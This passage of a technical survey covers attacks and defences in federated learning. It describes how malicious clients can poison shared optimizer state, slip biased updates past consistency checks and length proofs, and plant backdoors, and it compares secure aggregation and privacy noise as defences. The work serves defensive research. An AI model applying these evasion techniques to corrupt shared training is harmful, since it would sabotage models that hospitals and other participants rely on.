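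BadSFL computes its variate change with the Option II formula, so a server that recomputed the variate would accept it if the attacker had divided by the learning rate the server set. On CIFAR-10 the attacker trained at 0.05 and the honest clients at 0.001, so dividing by the attacker's own rate would leave a large mismatch. The attacker could avoid this by dividing by the server's rate instead. BadSFL is therefore a better example of a poisoned model with a matching variate than of an attack that depends on the server not checking the variate.

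### How a wrong second moment changes the step

Leaving aside ε and the bias corrections, Adam moves each weight by η · m/√v. Suppose m is 0.01 for some weight.

| Value of v | Step, in multiples of η | Passes v ≥ m² | Passes v ≥ m²/52.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | No | No |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are consistency checks that a server can run if a client uploads both m and v. If m and v use the same decay rate, they are weighted averages of g and g² with the same weights. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so an honest client's values then satisfy v ≥ m².

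Adam usually uses β₁ = 0.9 for m and β₂ = 0.999 for v, so the weights differ. Write a and b for the weights that m and v give to a gradient from s steps ago:

a = (1−β₁)β₁ˢ and b = (1−β₂)β₂ˢ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives m² ≤ v · Σ(a²/b), with the sum over all past steps, and

Σ(a²/b) = (1−β₁)² / ((1−β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)) = 52.9.

Honest values must then satisfy v ≥ m²/52.9, so the step is at most √52.9 ≈ 7.3 times η. This check applies to the raw averages m and v, before Adam's bias corrections.

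Neither check catches a v that is too large. A v of 10⁻² could come from an honest client whose gradients average 0.01 with batch noise of 0.1, which is common late in training. But a falsely large v can nearly stop a weight from learning. If 19 clients send a v of 10⁻⁴ and one sends 1, the plain average is 0.05 and the step shrinks by a factor of 22. An attacker could do this to only the few weights that matter for a rare word or disease, and overall accuracy would hardly change.

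Robust aggregation of v has its own risks. The step depends on 1/√v, so a bound on the absolute error of v can leave the step poorly constrained. Suppose the honest values of v have a mean of 10⁻⁴ and a spread of the same size. With κ = 1/3, the aggregate may fall to 0.42 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the step 54% longer. With κ = 1, the bound allows v = 0, and then only the tiny constant ε limits the step.

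The server also has to keep each client's m and v together. Suppose it runs Krum on the two vectors separately and picks m = 0.01 from one honest client and v = 10⁻⁶ from another, whose gradients are ten times smaller. The step is then ten times too long, even with no attacker.

### Methods that average second moments

Some methods share optimizer state because resetting it or keeping it separate on each client can make training worse. *FedAdamW* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) lists several. FAFED averages both of Adam's vectors, m and v, across clients. FedLADA averages only v, the second moment, and *FedAMS* found that averaging v was crucial to prevent divergence. FedAdamW is meant for large transformer models, where uploading all of v would double the traffic. Each client splits v into blocks, such as the parameters of one attention head, and uploads only the mean of each block. The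 server averages these means and sends them back as every client's starting value for v in the next round, while the clients reset m to zero.

A Byzantine client in FedAdamW can't choose v for a single parameter, but one false number changes the step size of a whole block. The server can't check that v ≥ m², because clients don't upload m, but it can compare each block mean with the shared starting value. After K local steps, an honest client's block mean is β₂ᴷ times the starting value plus an average of squares, which can't be negative. With β₂ = 0.999 and 50 steps, that mean must be at least 95.1% of the starting value. This limits small values much more tightly than the factor of 52.9, but again it doesn't limit large ones.

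Block means also avoid a problem that the median would cause if clients shared v for every parameter. In the rare-word example, five of seven clients have a gradient of 0, and the two that use the word have gradients of −0.3 and −0.4. The clients' second moments settle at 0, 0.09 and 0.16, so the mean is 0.036 and the median is 0. If clients otherwise follow FedAdamW late in training, the client with gradient −0.3 would take a first step of 1.6η with v started from the mean. Starting v from the median would make that step about 32η, or 20 times as long, even though the median is meant to limit the effect of outliers.

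*DP-FedAdamW* (2026) adapts the block means to differentially private training, in which clients add random noise. The squared noise inflates v, so the method subtracts the resulting bias. A server that checks v under this method has to allow for both the noise and the correction.

*DES-LOC* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2025) averages the model, m and v at separate intervals to reduce traffic between machines that train a language model. It bases the intervals on how long past gradients influence each vector. At typical decay rates, a gradient's weight halves after 13.5 steps in m (0.95) and about 693 steps in v (0.999). An error in v therefore lasts about 51 times as long as one in m. Synchronizing v less often gives attackers fewer chances to corrupt it, but each machine then uses a corrupted value for longer before the next exchange.

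DES-LOC also clips every coordinate of every gradient to a limit ρ, so the server can check whether v has risen too much. Iacob and colleagues show that v can change by at most 2ρ²(1−β₂ᴷ) in K steps, though the factor of 2 is unnecessary because v is never negative. With ρ = 1, β₂ = 0.999 and K = 16, an honest v can rise by at most 0.016. This limit is still loose for a weight whose v is 10⁻⁴, because the step would shrink by a factor of nearly 13 if the server adopted the largest permitted value.

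In training runs with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, DES-LOC communicated half as much as a method that synchronizes all three vectors together. Iacob and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that training survives machine failures and the arrival of new workers, not that it withstands false messages. No one seems to have published a test of FedAdamW or DES-LOC with Byzantine clients.

Their convergence proof for momentum suggests that an operator could avoid the risk by not averaging m, which wouldn't change the long-run convergence rate. But the proof doesn't cover leaving v unsynchronized. In a small test problem with very noisy gradients, methods that kept all optimizer state local or periodically reset it oscillated and didn't converge.

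### Keeping the second moment on the server

The server can instead compute v itself from the output of its robust rule. Clients then upload only gradients or momentum, so no client can report a false v. Molodtsov and colleagues do this in their experiments with Adam-style versions of BANT and AutoBANT. The server scales the gradients by its own second-moment estimate, then tests the scaled gradients against its trial data.

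Attackers can still influence v through the aggregate. Suppose the honest aggregate for a weight is 0.01, and attackers shift it by +0.05 and −0.05 in alternate rounds. The errors nearly cancel in m, which stays within 0.003 of the right value at β₁ = 0.9. But their squares don't cancel, so v rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026 and the step shrinks to about a fifth of its proper length. This slows training under Adam, whereas plain momentum would mostly average the errors out.

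### Robust aggregation with Muon and AdamW

Muon needs no second moment, so in the robust version by Malinovsky and colleagues, clients share only their momentum as optimizer state, and the server applies the aggregation rule to it.

But Muon also magnifies small errors, because it evens out strength across a matrix's directions. Suppose the honest momentum for a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Muon turns both diagonal values into 1. If attackers shift the small value by −0.02, to −0.01, Muon turns it into −1. An error too small to matter in an SGD step therefore reverses a full-sized part of Muon's step. The theory accounts for this by measuring errors in a norm that adds up the strengths of all directions. For a 512 × 512 matrix, an error can be up to 22.6 times as large in this norm as in ordinary distance.

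Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon with a version of AdamW that keeps both its vectors on the server. Each CIFAR-10 run had 20 honest clients with very different data and five additional clients, either benign or Byzantine. Both optimizers used the geometric median after averaging the clients' uploads in pairs. One attack pushed each coordinate against the sign of the honest mean, and the other sent the honest mean multiplied by −5. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a small vision transformer. It also gives perplexity, where lower is better, for a 38-million-parameter language model trained with seven honest and two additional clients and without pairing.

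| Task and optimizer | No attack | Push against the sign | Mean times −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AdamW | 64.7% | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Images, Muon | 66.5% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| Language, AdamW | 2.268 | 2.358 | 2.315 |
| Language, Muon | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.876 |

Muon did better than AdamW in every column, but on images the models trained with either optimizer lost most of their accuracy. The Muon clients also sent momentum with β = 0.9, while the AdamW clients sent fresh gradients, so some of Muon's advantage under attack may come from client momentum.

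To separate the effect of the optimizer's geometry from that of its training speed, Malinovsky and colleagues also started from the same trained image classifier and continued training with either Muon or a method that only rescales each weight matrix's update to a set length. Without an attack, accuracy was 91.4% for Muon and 90.8% for rescaling. Muon lost 1.9 points less than rescaling under the reversed mean and 0.8 points less under the push against the sign, though the 0.8-point difference could be chance. Most of Muon's lead in the earlier tests therefore seems to come from faster training, and a small part from greater resistance to attack.

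More smoothing did not always improve accuracy either. Under a milder push against the sign, with five Byzantine clients among 25, Muon reached 73.4% without client momentum, 82.7% at β = 0.7, 74.0% at β = 0.9 and 51.0% at β = 0.97. Some classes also did much worse than the average. At β = 0.9, accuracy on the worst class was 25.1%, compared with 72.4% in training without an attack.

The original attacks were too mild to test the aggregation rule. The mean of the paired updates did at least as well as their geometric median in all 12 settings where Malinovsky and colleagues tested both. They then let the attacker try four candidate messages on the geometric median in each round and send the most harmful. The geometric median helped against this attack, but accuracy still fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. With the mean, it fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, the level of guessing.

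## What can be inspected when updates are encrypted or noised?

Almost every test described so far requires the server to read each client's update. Many operators would prefer to prevent this, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. *DP-BREM* cites attacks that recovered training images almost pixel for pixel from shared gradients. Encryption can hide individual updates from the server, and random noise can limit what anyone learns from the results, but both remove evidence that robust rules rely on.

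### The server learns only a sum

Secure aggregation, which RFA used to compute a geometric median, reveals only the sum of the clients' vectors to the server. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) builds on a design in which pairs of clients agree on random masks, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4. Each pair shares a mask, which is 5 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. A sends 0.7 + 5 − 2 = 3.7, B sends 0.9 − 5 + 8 = 3.9, and C sends 1.4 + 2 − 8 = −4.6. The masks cancel when the server adds these numbers, so it gets the correct total, 3.0. Real protocols use modular arithmetic, which makes each masked number look random, and they can still recover the sum if a few clients drop out.

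In the seven-number example, the server would receive a total of 25.1 if the attackers each send 10, and 6.3 if they each send 0.6. It can't work out which client sent which number. This means it can't compute the distances between updates for Krum, sort the updates for the median, measure each update's angle for FLTrust, or track each client's history for FLDetector, so none of these rules can run as written.

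An aggregation rule can still be used on encrypted updates if each client can compute its own part of the rule from its update and public information. Norm bounding and centred clipping qualify, because a client can shorten its vector before encrypting it. A Byzantine client can skip that step, so the server needs proof that the client did it.

The server can also still check one part of the optimizer state. Under SCAFFOLD's Option II, if all clients use the same number of steps and learning rate, the server can compute the change in its variate c from the sum of the model changes and the number of participants, and ignore the variates that clients report. But it can no longer keep a separate total for each client, which was the defence against a small bias building up in c.

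### What a client can prove about a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove to the server that a hidden vector meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. The client first sends a commitment, a value that fixes the vector but doesn't disclose it. *RoFL* (2021) uses such proofs to enforce length limits on encrypted updates.

*EIFFeL* (2021) supports arbitrary checks on client updates. Each client splits its update into secret shares, and the other clients jointly verify them. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, *EIFFeL* reports training an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round.

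Communication is often the larger overhead. Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client has to send to prove that every coordinate of its update is within a limit. The figure was smaller for RoFL than for EIFFeL, though they extrapolated both.

| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters | If a client submits an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 31 KB | 705 KB | Depends on the aggregation rule |
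| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | The server doesn't notice |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB | The round fails |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB | The protocol removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | The protocol removes it |

ACORN-detect adds almost no traffic, but one malicious client can make every round fail. A laptop also takes up to 80 seconds to process a vector of 250,000 parameters. ACORN-robust can remove the malicious client, but this takes extra rounds of messages.

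*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cuts the number of message rounds to three. Clients encrypt their updates, the server adds up the encrypted vectors, and a committee of clients helps it recover only the sum of the keys. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. The ACORN-robust range is an estimate because its designers never implemented it.

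Ma and colleagues tested vectors of up to about 16,000 parameters, and a client needs about 15 seconds of computation at that size. If that time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with ten million parameters would take each client about two and a half hours per round. They describe their system as meant for small models.

Other designs save work by changing the setting. *PINE* (2023) verifies exact length limits when clients split their updates among several servers that don't collude. *OPA* (2024) pairs secure aggregation with a rule that adds signs instead of values, so clients only have to prove that every entry is 0 or 1, which limits each client to one vote per parameter.

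Each of these checks compares one client's vector with conditions known in advance. In principle, a system like EIFFeL could also check whether an update points in roughly the same direction as a gradient computed from the server's trusted data, but the server would have to publish that gradient, so attackers would know it too. Krum's test doesn't fit this form because whether an update passes depends on the other clients' updates.

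### Why a valid length is not enough

A server needs to limit both the total length of an update and the size of each coordinate. With only a limit on total length, an attacker can put the whole difference into one coordinate, which is the weakness Bulyan was designed to fix. In the million-coordinate example, a limit of 0.06 per coordinate would prevent that, but on its own it would allow a total length of 60, six times the honest 10.

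Even then, the 20 colluders who moved the plain mean by 2 in that example can pass both checks if they spread their shift evenly over all coordinates. Each proof covers only one round, so every proof remains valid as the shifts accumulate. Unless the honest gradients correct the drift, the shifts add up to 200 after 100 rounds, while the honest clients' batch noise adds up to only about 9.

Length limits are still worth having. *RoFL* found that they stop an attacker from replacing the whole model through a single client. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest lengths almost eliminated backdoor attacks that relied on exaggerated updates. But *RoFL* also found that limits did little against attacks that exploit a model's ability to memorise unusual examples, and Bell and colleagues warn that repeated attacks on rare inputs remain effective.

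### What privacy noise does to a robust rule

Secure aggregation doesn't protect the sum. Suppose 20 hospitals take part in one round and 19 of them in the next. If the model has barely changed, subtracting the second sum from the first gives a good estimate of the missing hospital's update. Ma and colleagues note that a server can infer client data this way from the sums of many rounds unless someone chooses the participants carefully.

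Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise. Removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means stronger privacy. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3. User-level privacy gives the same protection to a client's entire dataset.

If clients don't trust the server, each can add noise before sending its update. With a standard deviation of ν in each of d coordinates, the noise has a typical length of ν√d, and the honest spread σ grows to

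√(σ² + dν²).

A robust rule's error limit grows by the same factor. The table assumes σ = 10, ν = 0.01 and κ = 1/3.

| Parameters d | Length of the noise | Honest spread with noise | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10.05 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 10 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100.5 | 58 |

Private training makes this scaling hard to avoid. It caps the length of each example's gradient at a fixed value R and sets the noise per coordinate in proportion to R. A larger model therefore has more total noise, but the cap on its gradients stays the same. In the last row, the noise left in the plain average of 100 clients would have a length of only 10, yet attackers could hide an error of 58 among the noisy updates. Client momentum with β = 0.9 would shrink each client's noise from 100 to 23, which is still longer than the original spread.

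If clients trust the server, it can inspect their updates before any noise is added, then add noise once, after aggregation. With 100 clients, the noise in the sum then has a tenth of the standard deviation it would have if every client added the full amount. But the noise needed depends on how far one record can move the result, so averages tend to need less. In the seven-number example with two tens, changing the client value 1.1 to 1.2 moves the mean by 0.014 and the median by 0.1, so the median needs seven times as much noise. With 100 clients, it could need 100 times as much.

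Xiang and colleagues prove that under user-level privacy, even with a trusted server, the unavoidable squared gradient includes a term proportional to the model size d.

### DP-BREM: momentum, clipping and noise together

*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, USENIX Security 2025) keeps the server's calculation close to an average. Each client clips each record's gradient, averages the results and updates its own momentum. The server applies centred clipping to these momenta and adds noise to the sum. This version protects individual records, but everyone must trust the server to see the clients' momenta.

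The order of these steps matters in theory. Let ρ be the standard deviation of honest gradients and z the strength of the noise. Ignoring constants shared by all three cases, the convergence bound is proportional to

- ρ√(1 + f) without privacy noise;
- (ρ + z√d)√(1 + f) if clients add noise to their gradients;
- ρ√(1 + f + z√d) if the server adds it after clipping.

With 20 Byzantine clients, ρ = 1 and z√d = 10, these come to 4.6, 50 and 5.6. The proof assumes all honest clients have the same kind of data.

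It also assumes that its reference point, the previous aggregate, stays close to the honest mean. Noise can break this assumption in large models. With the paper's MNIST settings at ε = 3, the noise in the first aggregates has a standard deviation of 0.006 per coordinate. The full noise vector then has a length of 0.6 for 10,000 parameters and 6 for a million, while the clipping radius starts at 1. With a reference that far from the honest mean, clipping would shorten the honest clients' corrections as well as the attackers' deviations.

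Gu and colleagues compared DP-BREM with five other private methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, under label flipping, ALIE, IPM and Min-Max.

| Baseline | Where the noise enters | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedSGD | Trusted server | Length limit | Matched DP-BREM without attackers; weaker under IPM and Min-Max when attackers were numerous |
| DP-CM | Trusted server | Coordinate-wise median | Low accuracy even without attackers |
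| DDP-RP | Clients, each adding part | Proof of each coordinate's range | Vulnerable to label flipping |
| DP-RSA | Each client | Adding up signs | Low accuracy; no convergence on FEMNIST even without noise or attackers |
| DP-LFH | Each client's gradients | Client momentum and centred clipping | Accuracy fell sharply as attackers were added |

DP-BREM generally had the highest accuracy under attack, but it still lost much of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the Min-Max attack with 20% Byzantine clients cut its accuracy from 50.3% to 25.5%. The best clipping radius also depended on the attack, as these FEMNIST results at ε = 4 show.

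| Attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IPM, 20% Byzantine | 6.0% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Min-Max, 20% Byzantine | 55.4% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

The attackers in these tests knew only the data of the clients they controlled. Unlike ROP, none of the attacks started from the previous aggregate, although that would be an obvious choice against centred clipping.

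A second version, DP-BREM+, removes the need to trust the server with private data. Each client clips the difference between its momentum and the previous aggregate, then uses EIFFeL's method to prove that the result is no longer than the clipping radius. The clients generate the noise jointly, so nobody knows or controls it. This protects privacy even if the server cheats, provided that most clients are honest. However, the proof doesn't show that a client computed its momentum correctly, so a malicious client can still pass the check while adding a small, consistent bias each round.

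Gu and colleagues ran no accuracy experiments with the encrypted version, reasoning that its results would be identical. They report a running-time overhead of 8 to 16%, but only for the version with a trusted server. In Bell and colleagues' comparison, EIFFeL alone requires each of 100 clients to send 94 MB per round for a model with just 10,000 parameters, which would total 94 GB per client over 1,000 rounds.

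### Linking a client's messages across rounds

Stored state also complicates the privacy calculation. If clients add noise to their gradients before averaging them into momentum, a client gains no extra privacy when the server leaves it out of a round, because that round's gradient stays in the client's momentum and reaches the server later. DP-BREM instead measures how much one record can change the momentum. Its proof still assumes that choosing records at random gives fresh protection in every round, even though records from earlier batches also stay in the momentum. The reported values of ε may therefore be too low.

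In DP-BREM, each client stores its own momentum, so the server needs no history for individual clients. The server does need that history for methods that use cached momentum, FLDetector's predictions or totals of control variates. Under secure aggregation, the server may still know who took part. Armadillo, for example, gives every client a fixed identity, so the server can ban a client whose proof fails, but it can't compare what that client sent in different rounds.

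The server could link a client's messages across rounds using commitments instead of the vectors themselves. RoFL's commitments let the server add and subtract hidden values without seeing them. At β = 0.9, the gradient implied by two consecutive momentum messages is 10m_t − 9m_{t−1}, so the server could compute a commitment to that gradient and ask the client for a proof of its norm. A commitment in ACORN takes 32 bytes regardless of the vector's size, while a momentum vector with ten million entries takes 40 MB. This combination is a possible extension of the published tools that their designers have not tested.

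Proofs about the sum of a client's updates over many rounds could also expose a steady push. In the million-coordinate example, an honest client's batch noise adds up to a length of about 100 over 100 rounds, while an attacker that repeats the same vector reaches 1,000. Limiting the total to 150 would cut the attacker's average push from 10 per round to 1.5. But it would also exclude an honest hospital whose data shift its update by a steady 2 per round, because its total, including batch noise, would be about 224.

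Clients would have to store their earlier vectors and the secret values behind the commitments, which would give up an advantage of Armadillo. Its ordinary clients keep nothing between rounds, so the protocol stays private even if the attacker controls a different set of them each round.

Noise that hides what distinguishes an honest client can also hide an attack, and better cryptography can't remove this conflict. Suppose each client is a hospital that sends a number every round, adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts its number by 0.1 each time. The shift is too small to detect in one round, but averaging over 1,000 rounds reduces the noise to about 0.03, a third of the shift. The same averaging would reveal an honest hospital whose data make its number differ by 0.1. Record-level privacy may allow this, because it protects individual patients and not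 what distinguishes a whole hospital. User-level privacy has to hide the hospital's difference over all 1,000 rounds, and noise strong enough to do that also hides the attacker's shift.
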